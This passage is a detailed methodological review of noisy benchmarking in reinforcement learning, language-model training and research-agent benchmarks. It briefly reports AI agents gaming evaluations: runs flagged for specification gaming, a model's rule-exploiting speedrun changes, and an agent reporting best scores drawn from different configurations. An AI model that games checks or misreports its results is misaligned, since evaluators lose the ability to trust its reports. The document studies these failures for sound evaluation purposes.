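Agarwal and colleagues also examined SUNRISE, whose developers had tried eight combinations of settings and kept the best one for each game. They imitated this by giving DER a setting that had no effect and picking the best of its eight "values" for each game. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER. The gain came only from taking the highest of several noisy scores.

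More runs also confirmed some improvements. The lead of a program called SPR over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, so a careful reader might have dismissed it, but it became significant with more runs.

#### Interquartile means

Researchers have to combine the scores from all the games into one number, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the usual ways of doing this made the noise worse. Suppose a program plays four games twice each, with scores normalised so that 1 is the human tester's score:

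| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| D | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The mean of the eight scores is 1.54, which suggests that the program is well above human level, although it beats the human in only one game. The usual alternative is to average the runs of each game and take the median of those averages. The game averages are 0.15, 0.3, 0.7 and 5, so the median is 0.5. The median doesn't reflect how well the program did on games A and D, and would still be 0.5 if the program had scored zero in every run of game A.

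The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. Here it drops 0.0, 0.1, 4.0 and 6.0, and averages 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 to get 0.55. A very high score on one game can no longer dominate the result. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next, because it uses half of all the runs, while the median depends on one or two games.

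The median from a small number of runs can also be biased, and averaging it over many repetitions does not remove the error. For SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the median of 100 runs by 0.03, while SPR's improvement over one of its rivals was 0.08.

#### Bootstrap intervals

A *bootstrap interval* shows how much such a number might change if someone repeated the runs. A computer draws new sets of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed. Agarwal and colleagues recommend drawing separately within each game, so that every game keeps the same number of runs.

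One draw from the table might take 0.3 twice for game A, 0.1 and 0.5 for B, 0.6 twice for C and 4.0 twice for D. The middle four scores are then 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the interquartile mean is 0.50. The computer repeats this thousands of times, discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results, and reports the remaining range, which is 0.40 to 0.65 for these eight scores. If a rival program has an interquartile mean of 0.60, these runs are not enough to claim that it is better.

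Two programs may really differ even when their intervals overlap, so researchers should compute an interval for the difference itself. With five runs of each program, for instance, the interval for SPR's improvement over a program called DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18. Intervals from very few runs are also too narrow, because two or three runs rarely include an unusual one. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals for a combined score were reliable from about ten runs per game, but intervals for a single game's score needed at least 20 to 30.

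On Atari 100k, estimating the median with little uncertainty takes 50 to 100 runs. The interquartile mean takes far fewer, but it doesn't settle every comparison. On a larger Atari benchmark, the programs ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined claimed improvements on Procgen, a set of 16 games that test whether a program can cope with new levels. They calculated how often a supposedly better program beat the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several published improvements the figure was only 50% to 70%, and for one it was 40% to 50%.

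Some researchers have proposed fixing the seeds so that everyone gets the same result. Agarwal and colleagues ran DER twice with the same 100 seeds, and the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because graphics processors don't always do their calculations identically. Even if fixing the seeds worked perfectly, it would only reproduce one result, which could be unusually high or low by chance.

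### Understated starting scores in language models

A language model can also learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. It writes a solution to a problem, a program checks the final answer, and a correct answer earns a reward. The natural baseline is the same model before this training, so the measured gain is its score after training minus its score before.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven popular papers reported for their models before training. Most of the papers had significantly understated these scores compared with the developers' official figures and independent tests. Several models scored lower after training than their starting versions did in a better test. Likely causes included the wrong prompt format, unsuitable settings for generating text, a limit on answer length, or a checking program that failed to recognise correct answers.

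*Spurious Rewards*, the best-known of the seven, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on rewards that contained no useful information. The model started at about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It gained 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.6 with rewards for wrong answers, and 28.8 with correct rewards. But the same starting model scored 64.3% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), an independent study that tested many models in one setup. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from random rewards would be about 6 points.

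A reader raised two objections in the comments on an online version of the post. The first was that 49% seemed plausible. Qwen's paper gives only 55.4% for this model, even with four worked examples in the prompt. The authors replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH dataset, not MATH-500, and that the papers on two other training methods, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, had reported about 64% on MATH-500.

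The second, more serious objection was that a better test setup might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, leaving the gain from training as large as before. The authors agreed that both models should ideally be tested in the same setup, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models had not been released. They fell back on the narrower point that a higher score is not evidence that training improved the model's reasoning if changing the prompt or the generation settings also raises accuracy. The reader suggested that the papers provided too little evidence for their conclusions, which could still be correct.

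The objection is logically correct, but other results make it unlikely that the better setup would raise every model's score equally. In the *Spurious Rewards* tests, the model trained on correct rewards reached about 78%, so adding 15 points would put it at 93%. But when Hochlehnert and colleagues used their own setup to test three other versions of the same model trained with reinforcement learning, these scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. So the better setup probably helped the untrained model much more than it would have helped the trained ones, which had already learned to answer in the expected format. This comparison is indirect because the training methods differed. The same results also show that ordinary reinforcement learning still gained 12 to 15 points over the corrected baseline.

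The smaller gain from random rewards may have other causes. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO, a common training algorithm, on a choice between two equally good actions. It pushed the model towards whichever action it was already more likely to choose, while a simpler algorithm did not. If a model's most likely answer is usually right, this drift alone would raise its score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests that Qwen2.5's training data may have included the test problems, and notes that the surprising gains seldom appeared in other model families such as Llama. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the surprising results occurred only when the model was already strong at the task, while standard reinforcement learning also worked on harder tasks.

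### Thirty questions and many seeds

Even with better test settings, a model's score can change from run to run, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave nine models the same mathematics tests 20 times each. On AIME'24, a school competition with 30 questions, a model's score could vary by as much as 15 percentage points from one random seed to another. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so two or three lucky answers may account for a paper's whole gain.

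Hardware also affected scores. One model's average AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Switching the testing software made no difference for one model but lowered another's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models in one setup, averaging ten runs on the small tests. The table shows some of the models that developers had built by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's R1-Distill with 1.5 billion parameters. AIME'25 is the following year's competition:

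| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but none of the three models was significantly better than the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR gave robust improvements across the tests. This seems harsh on FastCuRL, which scored within about 3 points of DeepScaleR on all six tests and slightly higher on three.

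Training models to imitate worked solutions gave more consistent gains than rewarding them for correct answers. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from.

### A software bug in the standard method

This kind of imitation is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers commonly use it before reinforcement learning. From 2025, a series of papers proposed *mixed-policy* methods, which combine the two in a single stage, and reported that these beat the usual sequence. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many of the comparisons relied on a broken baseline.

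The larger of two bugs was in DeepSpeed, a widely used software library for training. To save memory, training software divides each batch of examples into smaller pieces, calculates a correction to the network from each piece, and adds the corrections together. When DeepSpeed kept part of this process in the computer's main memory, it passed on only the correction from the first piece and reported no error. The bug had entered the library in September 2024.

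The other bug was in how some training programs averaged the error. Suppose one piece of a batch contains 10 words with an average error of 2, and another contains 90 words with an average error of 1. The average over all 100 words is 1.1. The faulty code averaged the two averages and got 1.5, so each word in the short piece counted nine times as much as each word in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times in each condition:

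| SFT baseline | Average over six tests |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3% |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1% |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| Separate software without either bug | 53.8% |

The last row is the best evidence that the repair was correct, because two independent programs now give matching results. The mixed-policy methods had been trained in software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug had lowered only the baseline's results.

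After the usual second stage of reinforcement learning, the corrected baseline averaged 57.0% on a set of mathematics tests, compared with a published average of 53.2% for SRFT, the best mixed-policy method. On a Llama model the gap was wider, at 43.7% to 21.5%. With the second stage cut to a tenth of the steps, the baseline still averaged 55.6% and used about half as much computation as the less demanding of two mixed-policy methods that Limozin and colleagues measured.

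SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason. Its developers had used a learning rate ten times lower than the others did, and some of their other settings also differed. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3% with those settings and 53.8% with the usual ones. With the better baseline, SRFT's lead over plain fine-tuning shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. The tuning error had weakened this baseline about as much as a software bug had weakened another.

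The reversal is not complete, because on tests outside mathematics SRFT's published average of 62.5% was still above the corrected baseline's 59.9%. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five rival methods, once each, and got lower scores than the methods' developers had reported, although the corrected baseline also beats the reported scores on mathematics. They could not fully confirm how the developers of two methods had trained their baselines. A mixed-policy stage might also help a model that has already had proper fine-tuning, but none of these papers tested that.

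### What repeated runs can establish

Repeated runs measure how much a result varies when the code, settings and tests stay the same. A few runs can be enough to show that some differences are real. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a paper on training models to do machine-learning work, a new method beat a simpler one by an average of 20.8 points over three training seeds. The simpler method scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, so noise can't explain the gap. Large language models may also vary less between runs than simulated robots. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a standard deviation below 0.5 points between training runs of a model with 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1 point for a smaller one.

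Testing a finished model many times, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did, doesn't show whether the training method would produce an equally good model next time. That requires training the model again, which takes far more compute. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, accepts a single seed for some measurements, such as speed, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

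Running a model on AIME'24 a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of its average score on those 30 problems. Its score on 30 new problems of the same difficulty could still be several points higher or lower, because more runs don't add questions to the test. It could be much lower if the model had seen the old problems during training.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the number of seeds. *SD-Search* (2026) tests a new method for answering questions by web search against two others, training each with five seeds. The new method averaged 42.8%. It beat one of the others (40.4%) on every seed but only matched the second (42.9%). With only the first comparison, the result would have been just as repeatable, and readers would have taken the method for an advance.

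Like the poor setup on MovieLens, a bug doesn't show up in the spread between runs. In the experiment by Limozin and colleagues, three runs of the faulty baseline had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, while the bugs had lowered its score by 5.7 points. An evaluator who can do only one more run of a baseline will often learn more by using different software.

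## Benchmarks that score agents against published results

Limozin and colleagues found the faulty baseline because they retrained it. Several benchmarks for research agents take their reference scores from papers without retraining the models behind them. Meta's AIRS-Bench, released in February 2026, is worth examining closely because its developers recorded the papers and methods behind the reference scores that agents beat.

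### How AIRS-Bench chose its records

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 machine-learning tasks. In one, the agent has to answer arithmetic word problems, and its score is the share of correct answers. The agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor to write and train its own program and submit predictions for the test questions, without knowing the record or how anyone achieved it. The evaluators compare its score with the best one they found in the literature, which they call the human SOTA.

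The datasets came from the leaderboards of Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores, and each had a record that was set between 2020 and 2025. People then checked each record by hand, confirming the number in the original paper, making sure the metric and the test data matched, and replacing the record if they found a better one.

These checks work well for catching typing errors and mismatched test sets, but less well for catching outdated records, because confirming a score requires reading only one paper, while ruling out a better score requires searching the whole literature. None of the checks involved rerunning the old method.

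This produced about 100 tasks, which the developers cut to 20 to save computing time. They used a search program to find the subset on which the agents' average scores were closest to their averages on the full set, and the two averages were within 0.02 of each other for every agent. The developers did not consider the quality of the reference scores when choosing the subset, so if many of the original 100 were too low, the 20 probably include a similar share.

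### The four records that agents beat

Agents beat the recorded state of the art on four tasks and fell short on the other sixteen. The ride-sharing score is an average error, so lower is better.

| Task | Recorded SOTA | Best agent run |
|---|---|---|
| SICK, logical relation between two sentences | 90.5%, RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning (2023) | 93.1%, RoBERTa and DeBERTa combined |
| SICK, similarity of two sentences | 0.854, a sentence-embedding method (2024) | 0.89, three models averaged |
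| WinoGrande, what a pronoun refers to | 0.854, T5 with 3 billion parameters (2020) | 0.88, DeBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning |
| Ride-sharing forecasts | 1.185, a general forecasting model (2025) | 1.153, a small network trained on this dataset |

In the first SICK task, a program has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The record comes from "Curing the SICK and other NLI maladies", by Kalouli and colleagues. As the title suggests, they were interested in problems with the dataset and probably weren't trying to set a record. They fine-tuned one standard language model, RoBERTa. The agent trained two models on five different splits of the data, then trained a logistic regression to combine their outputs.

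Lupidi and colleagues describe this sensible solution as original, but combining models in this way is a familiar technique in machine-learning competitions. The instructions called the agent a "Kaggle grandmaster", after the best-known competition website, and suggested five-fold cross-validation. One of the agent's two models, DeBERTa-v3, is also newer than RoBERTa. Fine-tuning a single DeBERTa-v3 model would have shown how much of the 2.6-point gain came from the better model and how much from the combination.

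The method that holds the record for sentence similarity converts each sentence into an embedding separately so that it can search a large collection quickly. The agent only had to rate the given pairs, so it could fine-tune two networks to predict the similarity score directly and average their predictions with those of an embedding model.

The ride-sharing record comes from a general forecasting model that its developers had not trained on this dataset. The agent, which did train on it, had a 2.7% lower error. An ordinary forecasting method trained on the same data would be a more informative baseline.

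WinoGrande's record, set in 2020, is the oldest of the 20. The test consists of sentences such as "The vase fell off the shelf because it was too narrow", and the program has to decide whether "it" refers to the vase or the shelf. The people who set the record were aiming for a high score, but they didn't have DeBERTa-v3, which came out in 2021. The agent simply fine-tuned that model.

In each of the four cases, the agent had an advantage over the record holder that was unrelated to research ability: a newer model, training data for the task, or a looser goal. The results are therefore weak evidence that the agents found better methods than people had. They are still engineering achievements, since only 55% of all the agents' submissions were valid.

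### Rescoring WinoGrande

The WinoGrande record was probably out of date long before 2026. ST-MoE, a much larger model that Google researchers introduced in 2022, reportedly scored about 96%. If that figure is right and applies to the same questions, the agent's 88% was about 8 points below the state of the art instead of about 3 points above it.

Researchers classify WinoGrande in different ways, which may explain how such a result could be missed. AIRS-Bench files it under "coreference resolution" (working out what a pronoun refers to), while other researchers use it as a test of common sense. Someone who looked under only one heading could miss results listed under the other.

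The effect on the agent's normalised score depends on the benchmark's formula. AIRS-Bench first converts each score s to

φ(s) = −log₁₀(distance between s and a perfect score)

It then puts these converted values, instead of the raw scores, into the usual formula for a normalised score.

The logarithm gives equal credit for each tenfold reduction in the distance from perfection, so going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. Assume for now that the floor is 0.5, the score from guessing between two answers:

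| | Score | Distance from 1 | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.301 |
| Recorded SOTA | 0.854 | 0.146 | 0.836 |
| Agent | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.921 |
| ST-MoE, if confirmed | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.398 |

Against the recorded SOTA, the agent scores (0.921 − 0.301)/(0.836 − 0.301) = 1.16. Against the corrected SOTA of 0.96, it scores 0.620/1.097 = 0.57. Without the logarithm, the same correction would lower its score only from 1.07 to 0.83. The logarithm gives more credit for progress near the top of the scale, so it also magnifies errors in reference scores there.

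AIRS-Bench sets the floor at the worst score from any run of any agent, not at 0.5. Results that Hambardzumyan and colleagues published later imply a floor of about 0.19 on WinoGrande, far below what guessing would score, which suggests that some program had a bug. With that floor, the agent's score falls from 1.11 to 0.63, so the conclusion is the same.

The correction would reduce the number of beaten records from four to three but would hardly affect the benchmark's average. Across all agents and runs, the mean normalised score is 0.19 on WinoGrande and 0.21 on the whole benchmark. Halving every WinoGrande score would lower the overall mean by only 0.005. Even if all four beaten records were this far out of date, the mean would fall only to about 0.18. The count is more sensitive to such corrections because it depends entirely on references that happen to lie near the agents' best scores.

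### Many attempts with old models

Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of language model and scaffold, and ran each at least ten times per task. The count of four therefore rests on the best of at least 140 runs for each task, which makes a lucky success more likely. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because they report that 1.58% of results exceeded the SOTA. That is about 44 of 2,800 runs, or about 24 if they counted only valid submissions. Most of these results could still have come from one or two tasks.

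The agents were at a disadvantage because the 193 pretrained models the evaluators stored for them included no recent large language model. The evaluators gave 2021 as the date of the newest model, though the list includes a few later ones, such as Flan-T5 from 2022. Agents could also download other models.

This matters most on the tasks the agents failed. On the arithmetic stories, for example, the reference score is 94.2%, which researchers achieved by giving GPT-4 a carefully designed prompt. An agent that has to train a much smaller model on one processor is very unlikely to match that, however good its ideas are. The agents' mean normalised score on this task was 0.01.

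The reference scores in a single benchmark can be too easy to beat on one task and practically out of reach on another. Replacing WinoGrande's 0.854 with 0.96 would make the record more accurate but the comparison less fair, because no agent could train a model as large as ST-MoE on one processor in a day. AIRS-Bench uses one number to judge both whether an agent has advanced the field and whether it is as good as a human researcher. The first judgment requires the best known result, while the second requires the best result a person could get with the same models, hardware and time.

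These results came from GPT-4o, o3-mini, two sizes of gpt-oss, Meta's CWM and Devstral, and newer models have overtaken all of them. In March 2026, Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported that their agent AIRA2, running on Gemini 3, exceeded the recorded SOTA on six of the 20 tasks. On WinoGrande it scored 0.913, and a simpler agent running GPT-5 scored 0.915.

However, the WinoGrande reference was still 0.854. With a floor of 0.5, AIRA2 scores 1.42 against that reference and 0.69 against 0.96. The same reference applied to both results, so the agents had clearly improved, but the better result would still not be a record. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that scores at the theoretical maximum usually come from unfair solutions.

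A recorded SOTA can gain authority as other researchers reuse it. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), which bases its experiments on AIRS-Bench, describes each reference as the most recent public SOTA when the benchmark was published. Readers could not tell from this description that one of the references was six years old.

### Baselines that nobody ran to the end

In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) also started from Papers With Code. They gave agents a paper, its code, its data and its published score, and asked them to improve on it. They began with about 380 papers published after January 2024. A worker had 15 to 20 minutes per paper to install the code, find the data and check that training started on a single graphics processor. They discarded papers that failed these checks or would have needed more than 24 hours of training, which left 48 tasks.

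Moukpe and colleagues call these tasks reproducible, but they don't report training any of the models to the end. Their check shows only that the code starts, so the code may not reach the published score. If it scores lower, the agent has to make up the difference before it gets any credit. If it scores higher, perhaps because the authors later fixed a bug, the agent gets credit for that improvement.

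Running every baseline once would have taken at most 48 × 24 = 1,152 hours of computing, compared with about 3,000 hours in total for the agents' runs.

The best agent used GPT-5 with a scaffold that searches through many solutions. It beat the published score in 49.0% of runs when it had two 12-hour attempts per task, and in 33.9% when it had four 6-hour attempts. With a simpler scaffold, GPT-5 succeeded in only 9.4% of the 6-hour runs. Both scaffolds were compared with the same published scores, so errors in those scores are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the scaffolds.

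The 49.0% is harder to interpret on its own, because any improvement, however small, counts as a success. If the published score is the method's average, rerunning the code unchanged would succeed about half the time. On one molecular task, both 12-hour runs counted as successes, with an average improvement of 0.33%. Without repeated runs of the baseline, nobody can tell whether that improvement is more than noise.

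Agents could also ask for scores while they worked. If these came from the same test data as the final score, the agents could have raised their final scores further by keeping whichever version happened to do well.

### Improvements that look too large

Five of the 48 tasks accounted for 58% of GPT-5's total improvement in the 12-hour runs, so the average gain of 10.1% depends heavily on whether those five comparisons are sound.

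The largest gain was in summarising news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of a human-written summary appears in the same order in the program's summary. The published baseline was 27.4, so GPT-5's average improvement of 94.9% implies a score of about 53.

BART, a freely available language model from 2019, scored about 41 on this dataset by a common variant of ROUGE-L. The baseline of 27.4 was therefore either weak or calculated differently. A score of 53 would be remarkably high, which also suggests that the agent and the original paper may have used different variants of ROUGE-L or different test articles.

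Another odd result involves two tasks with the same forecasting horizon and the same dataset, ETTh1, which contains measurements from an electrical transformer. On one task, GPT-5 reduced the published error of the AMD method by 40.5%, from 0.427 to about 0.25. On the other, it reduced the error of the SOFTS method by only 1.8%.

If both tasks used the same measure and the two published methods were about equally good, the agent should have made similar gains on both. A difference in how the two tasks prepare the data or measure the error seems a more likely explanation for the uneven gains than the agent finding something on the AMD task that it missed on the other. An evaluator could check this by testing each of the agent's programs on the other task.

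The success rates for the simpler scaffold also seem to include some runs that got their scores by illegitimate means. On a task about detecting defects in manufactured parts, Claude Sonnet 4's 6-hour runs have a success rate of 100% and an average score of zero, and an audit flagged all of them for this "specification gaming". The audit flagged no runs with the search-based scaffold, so the problem doesn't affect the 49.0%. Moukpe and colleagues tested only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have overtaken.

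### The end of Papers With Code

Both benchmarks draw on Papers With Code, which no longer exists in its original form. The site linked papers to their code and ranked their results by task, dataset and metric. Contributors could enter results by hand, and the site's team also developed AxCell, a program that extracts scores from papers automatically. Moukpe and colleagues describe the site's metrics as human-verified, while Lupidi and colleagues rechecked each record before using it.

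Meta, which had owned the site since 2019, closed it in July 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, introduced a page of trending papers as a successor, but it does not replace the site's thousands of tables of results. Researchers now have to look for record results on the leaderboards of individual benchmarks, in model developers' reports and in papers. Lupidi and colleagues say that keeping track of the state of the art is harder than ever and call for a new shared site with results in a standard, machine-readable format.

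Until something like that exists, a benchmark's list of records starts to go out of date as soon as its developers finish compiling it. The risk of an outdated record is greatest for older datasets such as WinoGrande, because researchers may still report scores on them in papers about other topics, where someone looking for the record is unlikely to find those scores.

### ResearchGym and the score of doing nothing

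Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took more care with their reference scores. They chose five papers from leading conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the tests and the older baselines. The agent had to invent its own method. Before testing any agents, the researchers put the removed methods back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations. This rules out a mistyped or irreproducible state-of-the-art score, although it doesn't show whether the older baselines were well tuned.

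The weakness is in how they summarise the results. They divide the agent's score by the SOTA, so 1 means that the agent matched the removed method. The scale has no floor, and on most of the tasks the supplied baseline was already close to the SOTA. This table puts the baselines on the same scale, averaging over the two metrics where a task has two:

| Task | Supplied baseline | GPT-5 agent, best of three runs |
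|---|---|---|
| Learning new image categories in stages | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Labelling terms in materials-science texts | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Matching images with text | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Reinforcement learning from generated experience | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.76 |

An agent that submitted the supplied baseline unchanged would have averaged 0.95. A reader who sees 0.94 and 0.96 might think the agent nearly matched the best human work, when it had made the existing methods worse. Garikaparthi and colleagues point this out and report separately that the agent improved on the baseline in 1 of 15 runs.

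That one success was on the time-series task, which has two measures of how well an explanation identifies the data that mattered. On one, the agent scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the removed method. This margin is much larger than the variation between runs of either human method. On the other measure, the agent scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. Its method was still better than the baseline on average.

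Stronger agents came closer to the baseline methods they had been given, but still scored slightly lower. With twice the budget, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 scored 0.985 on learning image categories in stages, and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.979, against a baseline of 0.988. Codex also scored 0.966 at matching images with text, against a baseline of 0.976. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex too.

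Claude Code also produced an irreproducible result. For one set of photographs, it reported 79.0% for finding the text that matches an image and 79.3% for finding the image that matches a text. The scores came from different configurations, each of which scored about 0.1% in the other direction. The evaluators noticed this and rejected the result. An evaluator who copied both scores into a table without running the program would have credited one method with results that no single configuration achieved.

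Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 agent a short description of each removed method's main idea. It still scored below the supplied baseline on the tasks with reported scores. Poor ideas therefore can't fully explain its results, and difficulty carrying out experiments seems to have mattered more.

### Competition winners as the reference

Human teams in a competition have a reason to get the most out of their methods, and they all face the same test. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven research competitions from machine-learning conferences. It sets the organisers' baseline at 0 and the top human entry at 100, so an agent's score is the percentage of the gap between them it closes. When the researchers had to create a new test set, they reran the top human entry on it if the entry's code was available.

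With this scale, an agent can't get a high score by submitting the baseline. In ResearchGym, for example, the GPT-5 agent's best accuracy at learning image categories was 80.4%, compared with 86.8% for the baseline and 88.0% for the SOTA. That is 0.91 as a fraction of the SOTA, but it would be about −500 on the scale used by Zhang and colleagues.

Because the gap in the denominator is so small, raising that baseline by one point through better tuning would lower the agent's score to about −2,800.

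The best agent in MLRC-Bench, which used Google's gemini-exp-1206, closed an average of 9.3% of the gap when scored on the best of eight attempts per task. Most of that average came from two tasks, predicting rainfall (43.1%) and recovering the hidden phrases that trigger bad behaviour in a language model (12.9%). The agent averaged 1.8% on the other five tasks.

Neither large gain is strong evidence of new research. Zhang and colleagues say that solutions similar to the rainfall programs are easy to find online, and that the baseline for the hidden phrases was close to random guessing. With a baseline that weak, an agent gets credit for work that any competent entrant would do in the first hour.

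Averages over seven tasks are also sensitive to one bad result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best or joint-best score on four of the seven tasks, but it scored −94.7 on the task of making a model forget part of its training data, which reduced its average to −5.2. Without that task, it would have averaged 9.7, close to Gemini's 9.9.

The winning score in a competition is a demanding reference because it is the best of many entries and so includes some luck. Human teams also usually have weeks or months, while the agents had five hours per attempt, or ten for rainfall. The agents' models, which also included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 9.3% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

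### Scoring human methods by the agents' rules

Copying the best score for each metric can also create a reference that no human method has achieved. If one method is fast but inaccurate and another is accurate but slow, a reference that combines the speed of the first with the accuracy of the second would be better than either method.

*MLS-Bench* (2026) scores the best human baseline with the same formula as the agents. On each metric, the best baseline result counts as 50, and the theoretical maximum, where there is one, counts as 100. The best human baseline averages only 42.6 over 12 research areas, because different methods do best on different metrics and in different settings.

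Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1 without an agent scaffold, 14.5 points behind the human baseline. An evaluator who had used 50 as the human score would have put the gap at 21.9 points, overstating it by about 7 points.

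## Experiments that separate an agent's idea from tuning and luck

Even when the reference score is correct, an agent may beat it because it had a new idea, tried many settings of an old one, had a lucky run or broke the rules of the task. METR (2026) observed in July that people mostly report the cases where AI improved on a hard optimisation problem, and that the size of these contributions relative to human effort is hard to judge. Several experiments from 2026 therefore examine where an agent's gain comes from.

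*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, where the record stood at 1.98 seconds. Anthropic's model Fable found a downsampling technique that cut the time to 1.828 seconds, a real improvement of 7.6%. It also made changes that seemed to cut the time further, but an audit rejected them for exploiting the rules. The evaluators ran the solution 200 times, so noise is unlikely to explain the 7.6% gain. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement.

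### An ordinary tuning program as the control

An evaluator can use an audit to remove illegitimate changes, but needs a *control arm* to tell whether the legitimate ones required an agent. A control arm is a simple alternative to the agent that gets the same budget.

Karpathy's autoresearch, a public code repository from 2026, is well suited to such a test because the task is small. An agent receives a script that trains a language model with about 50 million parameters. It edits the script, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, checks the score and starts its next edit from the best version so far. The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. One agent lowered the score from about 0.991 to about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials.

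Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave the same task to standard tuning programs. They automatically extracted 14 settings from the script, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, and chose a range for each by hand. Every method started from Karpathy's settings and had 24 hours of training time, enough for about 300 full trials. They repeated each search with three seeds:

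| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | – | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | the whole script | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | the whole script | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
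| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

TPE and CMA-ES are classical search methods. TPE estimates which settings are more common in good trials than in bad ones and tries more of them. CMA-ES draws settings from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution as results come in.

When the Qwen agent could change only the 14 settings, it made tiny adjustments and did worse than random search. Other methods that used the same language model for tuning tried a wider range, but about half of their trials crashed because the network didn't fit in memory. They crashed about as often as random search, even though the language models had access to every earlier failure. TPE learned to avoid settings that caused these crashes, and only 11% of its trials crashed.

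Agents did much better when they could rewrite the whole script. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE, but the difference is 0.0002, with a standard error of about 0.002 over three seeds, so the two are effectively tied. The tie still weakens the case that the agent had found new ideas, since TPE can only adjust 14 values and improved the model about as much. The agent may have reached the same score through different changes, but it's impossible to tell from the score alone.

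The random seed also affected the classical methods' scores. CMA-ES scored 0.9741 with its best seed and 0.9829 with its worst. A researcher who ran it only once could have ranked it well ahead of TPE's average or behind the Qwen agent's average.

In the hybrid, CMA-ES proposes the settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, a language model sees the proposal, the distribution CMA-ES is sampling from, and recent results, and may replace the proposal. CMA-ES once proposed a batch size of 61, and the language model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better. The hybrid got worse when the language model reviewed too many trials. At 80%, the Qwen version scored 0.9902, hardly better than the starting settings.

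The hybrid with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, about twice the standard error. This suggests a real improvement, but Opus was the best of four language models in the hybrid, and the other three were within 0.0005 of TPE. Language models probably contribute useful knowledge here, but three seeds on one task are too few to measure how much.

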